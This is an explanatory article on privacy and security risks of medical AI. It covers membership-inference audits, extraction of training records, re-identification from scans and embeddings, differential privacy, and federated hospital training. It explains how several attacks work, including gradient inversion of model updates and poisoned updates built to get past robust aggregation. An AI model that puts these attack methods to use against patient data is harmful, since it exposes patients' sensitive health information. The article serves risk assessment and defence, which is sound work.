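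Encryption does not change the model's answer, so an X-ray altered by an evasion attack produces the same wrong diagnosis when encrypted. A poisoned update also does the same damage to the sum of updates. Encryption does not stop the finished model from leaking training records either. Anyone with the key can read all the data encrypted with it, so the hospitals need to keep the key from the server.

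Secure hardware keeps a program and its data in a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. The hospitals can also verify which program the processor is running. This is a more practical way round the conflict between secure and robust aggregation, because the protected program can read the individual updates, take their median and release only the result. But the hospitals must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from such processors by measuring their timing or memory use. The released median can still reveal something about patients, so it needs the same noise as any other result.

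## Audits of what trained models reveal about patients

A privacy budget limits what a model can reveal, but many medical models have none. Auditors can instead attack a finished model and measure what they learn about the people in its training data. This gives a minimum estimate of what the model reveals, because a better attack might recover more.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) ran one of the first audits to score each patient separately. They tested membership inference against models that diagnose disease or predict hospital admission, and found that a model that looks safe on average can expose a few patients almost completely.

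### How the attack tests one record

The attacker sends a patient's record to the model once and notes how confident the model is in the correct diagnosis. Models are often slightly more confident about records from their training data. The likelihood-ratio test sets a separate cut-off for each record because some diagnoses are easier than others. Any model will be confident about an obvious pneumothorax, while a faint one may score low even with a model that trained on it.

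In the full version, the attacker trains reference models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it. The attacker converts each model's confidence p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from those trained without it, and checks which curve better explains the real model's score.

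Suppose that, for one X-ray, models trained on it average 3.0 on this scale (95% confidence) and the others average 1.5 (82%), each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the hospital's model returns 2.8 (94%), that score is about 27 times likelier under the first curve, so the attacker concludes that the X-ray was in the training data. The distance between the curves determines how reliable the test is:

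AUC = Φ( (mean with the record − mean without it) / √(variance with it + variance without it) )

Here the AUC is Φ(1.5 / 0.71), or about 0.98. If the two means were only 0.1 apart, it would be 0.56, little better than guessing.

### Two hundred models for each data set

Most audits train one target model, attack every record and pool the results, so they don't measure the risk to any particular patient. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 target models on each of seven data sets, using a random half of the patients for each model. Each record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the rest. This let the team draw a bell curve for each group of models and calculate the record's AUC.

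| Data set | Contents | Patients | Task | AUC on the medical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 findings | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 findings | 0.851 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | Unknown | Benign, malignant or neither | 0.872 |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Eye diseases | 0.817 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.936 |
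| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions | 0.916 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Hospital admission | 0.815 |

A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because an attacker who correctly identifies one X-ray as training data knows that the patient was in the data. The team also kept all of a patient's records in the same half of the data. Their first split, by record, made the attack look weaker than it was, because a model that lacked one of a patient's X-rays had often trained on another.

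Taking the highest score among a patient's X-rays raises the results slightly. With 100 models on each side, chance alone moves an AUC near 0.5 by about 0.04, so a patient with 20 X-rays and no real exposure would typically score about 0.58. An effect this small can't explain scores of 0.95 or more.

In every data set, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, even though the pooled results were close to guessing. For example, an attack with an AUC of 0.99 for one patient in 1,000 and 0.50 for everyone else has an average AUC of 0.5005. Auditors often use a stricter measure, the pooled success rate when the attacker may make only one false accusation in 10,000, but it missed the exposed patients too. Knolle and colleagues therefore want auditors to report results for each patient or, if the data lack patient identifiers, for each record.

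### Larger models and smaller groups

The number of exposed patients rose steeply with the size of the model. On the skin photographs, no patients had an AUC of 0.95 or more with a network of about 1.5 million parameters. With a larger network of the same type, 1 in 10,000 did, or about two photographs. With a vision transformer, a still larger type of network, the share was 1 in 1,000 for images of 64 × 64 pixels and 1 in 10 for images of 128 × 128 pixels. Diagnostic accuracy also rose, so a developer would have had a good reason to choose the riskiest model.

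The last step is the most worrying because the jump from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 came mainly from larger images. The rest of the audit mostly used 64 × 64 images to save computing time, so models trained on sharper images may leak more than these tests indicate. However, the team chose training settings for the small network and reused them for all the larger ones, and better settings might have reduced some of the memorising. The skin data have no patient identifiers, so the audit counted each photograph as a different person.

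On CheXpert, exposure also increased with model size, though by a smaller amount. The vision transformers were less accurate there than the smaller networks, so a hospital that chose one would have had both more leakage and worse diagnoses.

Exposure also differed between groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records with the whole data set. In the emergency records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than expected. At that rate, a group that made up 10% of all records would make up about 23% of the most exposed ones. Black patients were over-represented by 31% and cancer patients by 18%.

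In the mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the model was trained only to assess breast density and never received the tumour findings. Images of extremely dense breasts were also over-represented, by 755%.

Most of the groups over-represented in the most exposed 1% supplied less than 20% of their data set. A model can learn what a common kind of image looks like from thousands of examples, but it may have to memorise an unusual one to classify it correctly. This would also explain why larger, more accurate models leak more. Group size is only part of the explanation, since its correlation with exposure was weak to moderate. Differences in breast density probably also distort the comparison between races in the mammogram data. The percentages describe who is in the most exposed 1%, so they do not mean that a typical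 Medicaid patient is easy to identify.

### What the attacker must already have

The attacker needs at least part of the patient's record, a model that returns its confidence as well as its diagnosis, and at least one reference model. In the emergency data, some patients remained exposed when the attacker had only 20 basic items, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. For some electrocardiograms, one of the twelve leads was enough.

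To see how little computation an attack could need, the team attacked two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The team used a newer version of the likelihood-ratio test that works with a single reference model, while an older version needs more than 100. They took the reference model ready-made from the same library and sent 25,000 images from each collection to both models. The attack does not need a graphics card, and its AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

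All the training images in this test came from one hospital and all the others from a second. A model trained on Stanford X-rays may be more confident about any Stanford X-ray, including those it wasn't trained on, so the attack may have worked partly by identifying the hospital. Knolle and colleagues say that these scores can't be compared directly with their other results, but that a real attacker would also face a mixture of sources. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to know where someone was treated, but less convincing for one who already knows the hospital and wants to know whether the patient was in the training set.

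The near-perfect scores came from the 200-model experiments, in which the auditors controlled how every model was trained. An outsider with one borrowed reference model would probably do worse, and might not be able to tell which patients were exposed. Federated learning would not protect the exposed patients, because the attack targets the finished model.

How much an attacker learns depends on who was in the training data. If a model was trained on the general population, knowing that someone was in the data may reveal very little. But one published model predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work, and all its training patients had cancer. An attacker who obtained someone's blood results could learn from that model that the person has cancer, even if the results did not show it. The study's co-author Ben Glocker, quoted by Ntumba for Imperial College London, also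 counts models trained on patients from a single hospital as sensitive.

### Differential privacy in the same audit

Knolle and colleagues repeated the audit on models trained with differential privacy on the electrocardiograms and mammograms. Patients' scores fell as the privacy budget became smaller. In most tests, no score exceeded the limit that the budget implies for a single record, but at ε = 1 some did.

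For Gaussian noise, the limit on membership inference can also be expressed as a maximum AUC, Φ(μ / √2). With δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 0.58 at ε = 1 and 0.88 at ε = 8. These limits apply to a single record, here one image, but the mammogram collection averages more than 18 images per patient. At ε = 1, the limit rises from 0.58 for one image to 0.83 for five and above 0.99 for 18. An ε of 1 therefore guarantees almost no protection against membership inference for the average woman in that data set, although her actual exposure may be much lower.

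The guarantee never covered a whole patient, so it did not fail. Some of the excess over 0.5 may also be measurement error, because 0.58 is only about two standard errors higher. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection against these attacks requires differential privacy at the patient level.

### Models that repeat records

Extraction is worse than membership inference because the attacker obtains a record they did not already have. An attacker can extract records by making a model generate thousands of outputs and then using a membership test to pick out those most likely to be copies. Knolle and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted training records from language models and image generators, including a production chatbot-style model, although these were not medical systems.

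*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in a model of health records. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks.) The model, EHRMamba2, was trained on a public collection of hospital records and continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. The team gave it part of a real patient's history, with any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

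| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from demographic details only | Flagged from the first 50 codes | Correct among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health condition | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

Someone who knows only a patient's age and sex therefore learns nothing sensitive from this model. Someone with 50 codes from the record learns more, but the flags covered at most 11% of the patients who had the diagnosis. The test also counts good medical reasoning as a possible leak. In one case, the history included a very low count of a type of immune cell and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another, the history of a 48-year-old included little more than falls and a short emergency visit, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations.

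Tonekaboni and colleagues treat the alcohol case as suspicious because the history contained no clear sign of the diagnosis. A doctor might also suspect alcohol after repeated falls, so the prediction alone does not prove that the model memorised the patient's record. Comparing models trained with and without that patient, as Knolle and colleagues did, would help to settle this. If both models predicted alcohol abuse equally often, the prediction would come from general patterns. The closest matches between generated and real histories consisted mainly of routine laboratory tests with normal results, which makes them less alarming.

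Free text gives a model more to memorise. *De-identification is not enough* describes a membership test on a program that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The program had learned from 8,066 notes without identifiers, but the attack still reached a pooled AUC of 0.79, far above the near-guessing scores in the 2026 audit. Shortening the notes from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 reduced the attack's AUC to 0.76, but the program's accuracy score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65. Removing identifiers did not prevent the attack because the attack compares whole notes, and the remaining text is still distinctive.

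Image generators trained on medical scans can produce pictures very similar to real patients' scans, according to *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. Hospitals may want to share generated images in place of real ones, but a near copy does not protect the patient's privacy. Near copies can also be hard to detect because they may be shifted, flipped or cropped.

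*Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* describes an automatic check that estimates the risk that a generated image could identify someone. The check turns each image into a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint, then computes a risk score from these fingerprints. The score had to be calibrated separately for each data set. One type of fingerprint was better at catching flipped copies and another at catching cropped ones, so a developer who tries only one type could miss copies that the other would find.

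Synthetic tables carry a similar risk. InfoOggi's *Intelligenza artificiale negli ospedali, i cinque rischi per la privacy dei pazienti* summarises a 2026 systematic review of 22 experiments. In one study from the review, attackers reached a precision above 0.9 for up to 44% of the patients in partly synthetic health records, where some original characteristics can remain recognisable. Fully synthetic records were more resistant.

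Publishing a model's weights gives attackers another route to its training data. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* explains how researchers had previously recovered training images from the weights of fine-tuned models. The researchers first reconstructed the list of numbers that the model computed for an image, then turned that list back into a picture. They used general images, which differ substantially from medical scans.

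### Patients recognised from scans and heart traces

An attacker can re-identify a patient by using a model to match two images of the same body, one with a name and one without, as Packhäuser and colleagues did with chest X-rays. This requires no leak from the model's training data. In the systematic review, 12 of the 22 experiments were on re-identification, more than on any other privacy risk of medical AI. The review lists successful matching with electrocardiograms, CT scans, retinal images and tissue slides.

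Off-the-shelf foundation models reportedly recognised the right patient in 26–46% of cases, while systems trained for the task reached 94% on cross-sectional scans of the retina. On tissue slides, the best accuracy was 80%. InfoOggi, which gives these figures, does not give the number of patients in each search, and picking one patient out of 100 is much easier than picking one out of 100,000. Readers would have to check the individual studies in the review, which is on ScienceDirect, before comparing the rates.

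Head scans can reveal a person's face. *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories* describes a 2019 study in which researchers removed the identifying text from head MRI files but left the facial features in the images. The researchers could still reconstruct people's faces and identify them. Some laboratories reduce this risk by blurring or removing the face before they share a scan.

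Even after the face is removed from a scan, the shape of the brain is distinctive. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested embeddings, the lists of numbers that a foundation model computes from a scan. A hospital might share embeddings instead of images, believing they are anonymous. On one data set, even the embeddings that were hardest to match identified the right patient in more than 89% of searches, although the models had not been trained to recognise people. For one model, three anatomical measurements alone gave nearly the same result as the full embeddings, so a patient's anatomy probably accounts for much of the risk.

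*Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* (Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the same problem in other medical images. It is difficult to design a model that keeps the details doctors need and discards those that identify the patient, because they are often the same. In the brain study, a model trained to outline organs produced the embeddings that were hardest to match on one data set, perhaps because it needs less information about individual differences. But on the other data set, its embeddings carried a higher risk of re-identification than those of some models made specifically for brain scans.

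As with chest X-rays, an attacker needs a named scan or heart trace to start from. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) considers an attack on its matching system highly unlikely because databases that link retinal images to names usually stay inside clinics. The paper acknowledges that such databases can leak, and its model is available only to verified users under a licence.

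Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends partly on who has the data. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* reports on a commentary in which Rui Santos's group expresses "cautious optimism" that better model design and rules on use can control re-identification by foundation models. *De-Anonymization of Health Data*, a survey of the field, finds that researchers have paid little attention to practical attacks in health care. The optimism may be justified, but few studies have tested it under realistic conditions.

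The attacker's means also matter in European law. In case C-413/23 P, the European Court of Justice linked the classification of data as personal or anonymous to the means reasonably available for identifying people. A retinal image could then be personal data for a clinic that has the patient's name and anonymous for a laboratory that has no way to find it. The image could become personal data for the laboratory too if a matching model and a leaked database made it possible to identify the patient.

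### The accuracy cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy reduces membership inference and extraction, but the noise it adds makes models less accurate. In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies from before March 2025 to see how much accuracy models lose. The table shows some of their results. AUC and accuracy are different measures, so the rows are not directly comparable.

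| Data and measure | No privacy | Moderate budget | Strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, AUC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99.1% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69.1% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

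With a privacy budget (ε) of about 8 to 10, the models trained on scans lost very little accuracy. With strict budgets, the brain MRI model made nearly twice as many errors, and the skin model's accuracy fell from 69% to 43%. In one study of tissue slides, accuracy was 78% at ε = 10 but 81% at ε = 2.9, although the smaller budget requires more noise. Differences of a few points can therefore come from variation between training runs.

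Mohammadi and colleagues found larger losses with small or varied data sets, as the mathematics predicts for small ones. The table can't show the effect of size on its own, because the studies also differ in type of data, task difficulty and model design. A clean test would train models on progressively smaller parts of one large collection at the same ε and compare the results.

In one chest X-ray study, models trained from scratch with differential privacy failed to learn useful features, while those that started from a pretrained network kept most of their accuracy. Pretraining usually uses public data and needs no noise, so only the fine-tuning on patients' records uses up the privacy budget. A developer who starts from a pretrained network also inherits any backdoor in it.

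The loss in performance may also differ between patient groups, but only five studies in the review checked. In the speech study, noise harmed some age groups more than others. A large study across several institutions found that the loss depended on how difficult the diagnosis was and did not correlate with group size. At ε of about 5 to 10, the gaps between groups stayed stable, and some under-represented groups did better. Other researchers have warned that noise hurts minorities most, because a model has fewer of their records to learn from. There is too little evidence to say which result is typical.

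The trade-off between privacy and accuracy matters most for the patients whom Knolle and colleagues found to be most exposed. A model may need to memorise unusual records to diagnose unusual patients well, and differential privacy limits that memorisation. People with rare findings could therefore gain the most privacy and lose the most accuracy from the same noise. To test this, an audit would have to report attack success and diagnostic errors for the same patient groups at several privacy budgets.

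Knolle and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, citing recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly. Their own private models could probably have been more accurate, because the team chose the training settings once, at ε = 100, and did not adjust them for stricter budgets. But the small losses in the review mostly come from ε of 5 to 10, and protecting whole patients requires more noise than protecting single images at the same ε. A vendor who reports a small loss of accuracy should say whether the privacy budget covers an image or a patient.

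Answering questions does not use up more of the privacy budget of a finished model trained with differential privacy, because the model already contains the noise. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend limiting each user's questions, as though every answer reduced the protection, but their own explanation of the method shows that such a model doesn't need these limits. Retraining does use more of the budget, as does a system that consults the raw records to answer each question.

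Another method, private aggregation of teacher ensembles, adds noise to a vote count instead of to the training steps. A developer divides the records among, for example, 50 models, and each one votes on the diagnosis for a new image. A final model learns only from the noisy results. If all of a patient's records go to the same model, that patient can change at most one vote, so the protection covers all of their records.

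Each voting model learns from only one fiftieth of the data, so the method suits large collections. Where the data could be divided this way, studies in the review reported better results than with noisy training at small privacy budgets. More than a third of the studies on such alternatives left out essential details, such as ε, δ or the accounting method, so a hospital could not check their privacy claims.

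## Hospital collaborations that train models without pooling records

Laws and contracts often prevent hospitals from pooling their records to train a model on more patients than any one of them has. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own records and the hospitals exchange the model instead. This protects patients only during training, because an attacker can still query the finished model for information about them. How well it protects them during training depends on what the hospitals send and who can read it.

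### One round of training

Google introduced federated learning in 2016, according to the systematic review *Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field*. A central server usually coordinates the training, and each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a short time, which changes the model's numbers slightly.
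3. Each hospital sends its changes, called an update, back to the server.
4. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

The most common way to combine them is federated averaging, which weights each hospital by its share of the cases:

new value = sum over hospitals of (hospital's cases ÷ all cases) × hospital's value

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 600, 300 and 100 X-rays. One of the model's numbers starts at 0.50, and after local training it is 0.56 at A, 0.50 at B and 0.40 at C. The server sets it to the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.526. It does the same for the model's other numbers, often millions of them, and repeats the process for dozens of rounds. Whoever runs the server, or breaks into it, can therefore collect dozens of updates from each hospital.

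### The COVID-19 study

In spring 2020, a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built a model to predict how much oxygen a patient with suspected COVID-19 would need. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes how 20 institutions then retrained it together on 16,148 cases. The model used one chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs and blood results.

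Each site also trained a model on its own data for comparison. For predictions 24 hours ahead, these single-site models had an average AUC of 0.795 on patients from the same site and 0.667 on patients from all the sites, against 0.920 for the joint model in both tests. The joint model also worked at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training. At the largest, it caught 95% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, and wrongly flagged about 12% of the others.

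The gains were large partly because some single-site models had very little training data. One site had only two severe cases among its test patients. Because the records never left the hospitals, the team could not compare the joint model with one trained on pooled data. The chip company NVIDIA, which supplies hardware and software for such projects, organised the study.

The privacy protection was weak. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, a 2021 preprint by Flores, Dayan and colleagues, reports that the sites sent their updates over encrypted connections. The team also tried sending only the largest 25% of the changes in each update, and the model did about as well. The published article discusses this under the heading of differential privacy, but leaving out small changes adds no noise and sets no privacy budget. The largest changes may also reveal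 the most about the records. The article's discussion of these measures includes no test attack.

Between August and October 2020, the team ran 140 experiments. A differential privacy guarantee would have had to cover all of them, not just the final model.

### The brain-tumour study

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour, and it is rare enough that no single hospital sees many cases. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline the tumour on MRI scans, which helps surgeons and radiotherapists plan treatment. The study is widely known for its 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but fewer sites than that trained together:

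- 49 hospitals and research centres, with 5,493 cases, took part in the federated training.
- 16 sites contributed 231 cases through an existing public collection, which the organisers added to the training as if it were one more participant.
- 6 sites, with 590 cases, took no part in training and supplied patients for testing.

The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two outlines, so a perfect match scores 1. The score for the tumour core, the part a surgeon would remove, rose 33% on test cases from the participating sites, from 0.62 to about 0.82, and 27% on cases from the six outside sites.

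These gains are relative to the starting model, which had learned from only the 231 public cases. For comparison, each of the four largest sites trained its own model from the same starting point, and the team averaged their outputs. On 154 outside patients, this combination did not differ significantly from the federated model, although the four sites held only about a third of the data. The final federated model was also not significantly more accurate than an early version developed on 2,471 cases. The 154 patients may have been too few to reveal a difference, but adding more partners may not always improve the model.

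The protections were stronger than in the COVID-19 study. All connections were encrypted, and the server combined the updates inside secure hardware, so its operator could not read them. Pati and colleagues did not use differential privacy. The participants already knew and trusted each other, and the team considered the other measures sufficient. They report no test attack and leave a detailed assessment of privacy to future research.

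### Gains over single hospitals and pooled data

*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review with 8,149 comparisons between models. Pooled training beat federated and similar methods in 78% of comparisons on measures such as accuracy and the Dice score, but in only 51% on AUC-type measures. Where both approaches were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Federated and similar models beat single-site ones in 83% of the comparisons on accuracy.

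Small hospitals gain the most from federated training. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

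Federated training can beat single-site models and still predict poorly. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), the advantage of federated training at outside clinics grew from 0.041 with three sites to 0.097 with 50. Yet the best federated AUC at those clinics was 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and pooled training with 50 sites reached only 0.613.

### Live deployments in 2025 and 2026

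Recent announcements often give the number of hospitals that have installed the software, which can be much larger than the number that have trained a model together. Garcia-Dias and colleagues distinguish between the two numbers. The table follows their comparison, with the brain-tumour figures corrected as above.

| Network | Hospitals or centres connected | Took part in live joint training | Data in that training |
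|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour study | 55 | 49 | 5,493 MRI cases |
| RACOON, Germany | 38 | 6 | 582 lung CT scans |
| FLA³, four countries | 5 | 2 | Blood counts |
| CODA, Québec | 8 | None; four sites simulated | Public intensive-care data |
| FLIP, UK and Thailand | 2 | 2 | Synthetic chest X-rays |

In this comparison, the 2022 study is by far the largest live training run. CODA covers more than a million patients but has used its real data for statistical analysis rather than training. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that 24 of 25 blood-donation centres got a better model through FLA³, but Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that the 25 centres were simulated by dividing up the data from a single trial.

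Garcia-Dias and colleagues, who built FLIP, acknowledge its small scale. The run between Britain and Thailand used synthetic X-rays, so it put no patients at risk but couldn't show how well the system protects real ones. Their main feature table covers about 30 platforms. It has columns for whether hospitals approve each project and whether the software enforces rules, but none for secure aggregation, differential privacy or attack tests, so a hospital choosing a platform from the table would have to ask about all three.

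Practical constraints in a live project can also create new security risks. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes how hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg jointly trained a model on scans of children having radiotherapy. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the two sides passed the model through a cloud storage service in every round. The service was secure, but it gave intruders one more place to look for model updates.

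Attackers can also exploit flaws in the federated learning software itself. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite an August 2026 security advisory about a flaw in a component that works with six of the main federated learning programs. An attacker who took over the central server could use the flaw to run code on a participating hospital's computer. That could be much worse than reading a model update, because the code might reach patient records directly. Four of the eight general-purpose programs the team examined are no longer viable open-source projects, so similar flaws in them may go unfixed.

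### Rebuilding images from updates

Gradient inversion is the main threat to patients during federated training. The attacker needs the current model and one hospital's update, both of which the server normally has. The one-weight-per-pixel model from the discussion of poisoning shows why an update can contain a whole image. For a single X-ray, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error, p − y, times the pixel's brightness, x. Most models also have a constant term, whose gradient is p − y. Dividing the weight's gradient by the constant term's gradient gives x. If these gradients are −0.28 and −0.4, the pixel's brightness was exactly 0.7.

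With two X-rays in the batch, the update contains only averages. If the prediction errors are −0.4 and 0.1 and the pixel's brightness is 0.7 in one image and 0.2 in the other, the average gradient is −0.13 for the pixel's weight and −0.15 for the bias. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.87, which matches neither image.

In a deep network, the attacker usually can't solve for the image directly, so they start with a random image, compute the update it would produce, and adjust the image until that update resembles the real one.

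Several experiments have applied this to medical images:

- **Chest X-rays.** *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* simulated 36 institutions with two large networks. The attack recovered individual X-rays from the updates of both, and worked especially well late in training.
- **Segmentation.** In *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021), unprotected updates put the training data at risk of full reconstruction. With larger networks, however, the attacker needed the outline that an expert had drawn on the scan, which an outsider would rarely have.

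Batch size clearly affects how well gradient inversion attacks work. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), which used non-medical images, concluded that batches of fewer than 32 images are unsafe even with some weak defences. It also found that the attack works less well if hospitals withhold the batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages that many networks compute from each batch. But a batch size that was safe in 2021 may not be safe now. *GUIDE* (2025) trains a second network to clean up the blurred images that an inversion attack produces, and tests it on batches of 4 to 256 images. The cleaned images were closer to the originals even when the attack had run only briefly.

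Evidence is mixed on whether model updates become harder to invert as training proceeds. *Enabling End-to-End Secure Federated Learning in Biomedical Research on Heterogeneous Computing Environments* (2023) cites earlier work in which more training made inversion harder, whereas the chest X-ray study found the opposite. The networks and data differed, so a hospital shouldn't rely on any stage of training being safe. The 2023 paper treats an update from one image, one batch and one round as the easiest target. Real updates normally combine many images and steps, so laboratory results for single images exaggerate the risk to a large hospital.

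Hospitals with little data gain the most from federated learning, but they are probably also the most exposed to gradient inversion, because averaging over fewer patients protects their updates less.

The best-tested defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training. In the segmentation study, the attack obtained no usable information from models trained this way, with every network tested. The study tried only that attack, and a privacy budget that stops image reconstruction may still allow membership inference. Another defence mixed the images to disguise them and removed 90% of the numbers in each update. At a batch size of 32, it made the reconstructions almost unrecognisable but lowered accuracy by about 7%.

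Updates can also reveal facts about a hospital as a whole. *A Privacy-Preserving and Attack-Aware AI Approach for High-Risk Healthcare Systems* (Kalodanis, Feretzakis and colleagues, 2025) cites 2022 work in which an attacker inferred population-level statistics from updates after a few training steps. The paper proposes combining federated learning with cryptography whose strength adjusts to the risk, but presents this as a blueprint, not as a system that hospitals have used. The encrypted connections in the large studies above protect updates from eavesdroppers between the hospital and the server, but not from the server's operator.

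### A dishonest hospital

A small hospital can distort the average even when hospitals are weighted by size. In the three-hospital example, C holds a tenth of the X-rays, but if it sends −3.86 instead of 0.40, the average falls from 0.526 to 0.10. C could also overstate its number of cases, because the server cannot count records that it never receives.

Honest mistakes do much less damage. In the brain-tumour study, Site 48 had drawn some tumour outlines incorrectly, but it had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the total, and the joint model kept improving. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (2022) likewise found that wrong labels on a tiny subset of one class did not affect accuracy under federated averaging. These results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, in which a hospital can enlarge its update.

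Robust aggregation rules should limit the damage. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) tested four of them, including the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Corrupting a participant's training records had limited success against these rules. The researchers therefore altered the updates directly to get past them, both with and without the attacker knowing which rule the server used.

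*DISBELIEVE* (2023) applied the same idea to three public collections of medical images. Its attack keeps the corrupted updates close to the honest ones, which makes them hard to detect as outliers. Classification performance fell by as much as 28%, a larger drop than two earlier attacks caused. The damage in a real federation would depend on how many participants the attacker controlled.

Data often differ between honest hospitals, which makes a corrupted update harder to detect. In the COVID-19 study, X-ray brightness varied between sites with the make of scanner and the imaging protocol. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) trained a model at two sites whose patients differed in case mix and in why they had been tested. FedMAP, a method that adapts the model to each site, did better there than averages weighted by size. A rule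 that discards outliers might instead remove an unusual hospital's contribution.

The small size of current projects is a more basic problem. The median of two updates is the same as their mean, so robust aggregation does nothing in a two-hospital federation, and secure aggregation can't hide one partner's update from the other. The live projects linking Utrecht with Heidelberg and Britain with Thailand, and the one on iron deficiency, each had two sites, so their main protection is trust between the partners. A federation of six hospitals, as in the German lung study, could in theory withstand two corrupted ones.

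### Tracing a fault to its source

Abtahi and colleagues argued that federated learning makes poisoning harder to trace because each hospital can examine only its own records. Site 48 is a useful test of that claim, although its errors were accidental. The organisers compared the model's scores across sites and identified Site 48 by its unusually low ones, but only after training had finished. They still needed a small shared sample of the site's data to see what was wrong, and they don't know how much better the model would have been without the faulty cases.

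A dishonest hospital could falsely report good scores, so investigators would need other records, which some platforms now keep. FLIP records each hospital's decision to join a project and cannot run a job at a hospital that has not approved the project. Since a release in September 2026, the central administrator can no longer approve a project on a hospital's behalf. FLIP also adds a record of the participating sites to each exported model, but whoever packages the model writes that record, and the central server does not confirm it. In the iron-deficiency project, a program blocked any transfer that broke the agreed rules and recorded the attempt in an audit log. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, want every federation to keep such logs, along with earlier versions of the model that it can restore.

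These logs record who took part and when, but not whether an update was poisoned. To investigate that, the server would have to keep every hospital's updates, so that investigators could repeat the averaging without one hospital and see whether the fault became weaker. But the archive would be an ideal target for gradient inversion, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from creating it. As a compromise, each hospital could store its own updates and the server could keep only a hash of each one. If a fault appeared later, investigators could request the updates and use the hashes to check that nobody had altered them.

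Abtahi and colleagues are therefore right about individual records, but federated learning can make it easier to identify the hospital responsible if someone keeps the right logs. Pooled data offer the same advantage if each record is labeled with its source, and they also let one team inspect all the records together.

### Taking the analysis to the records

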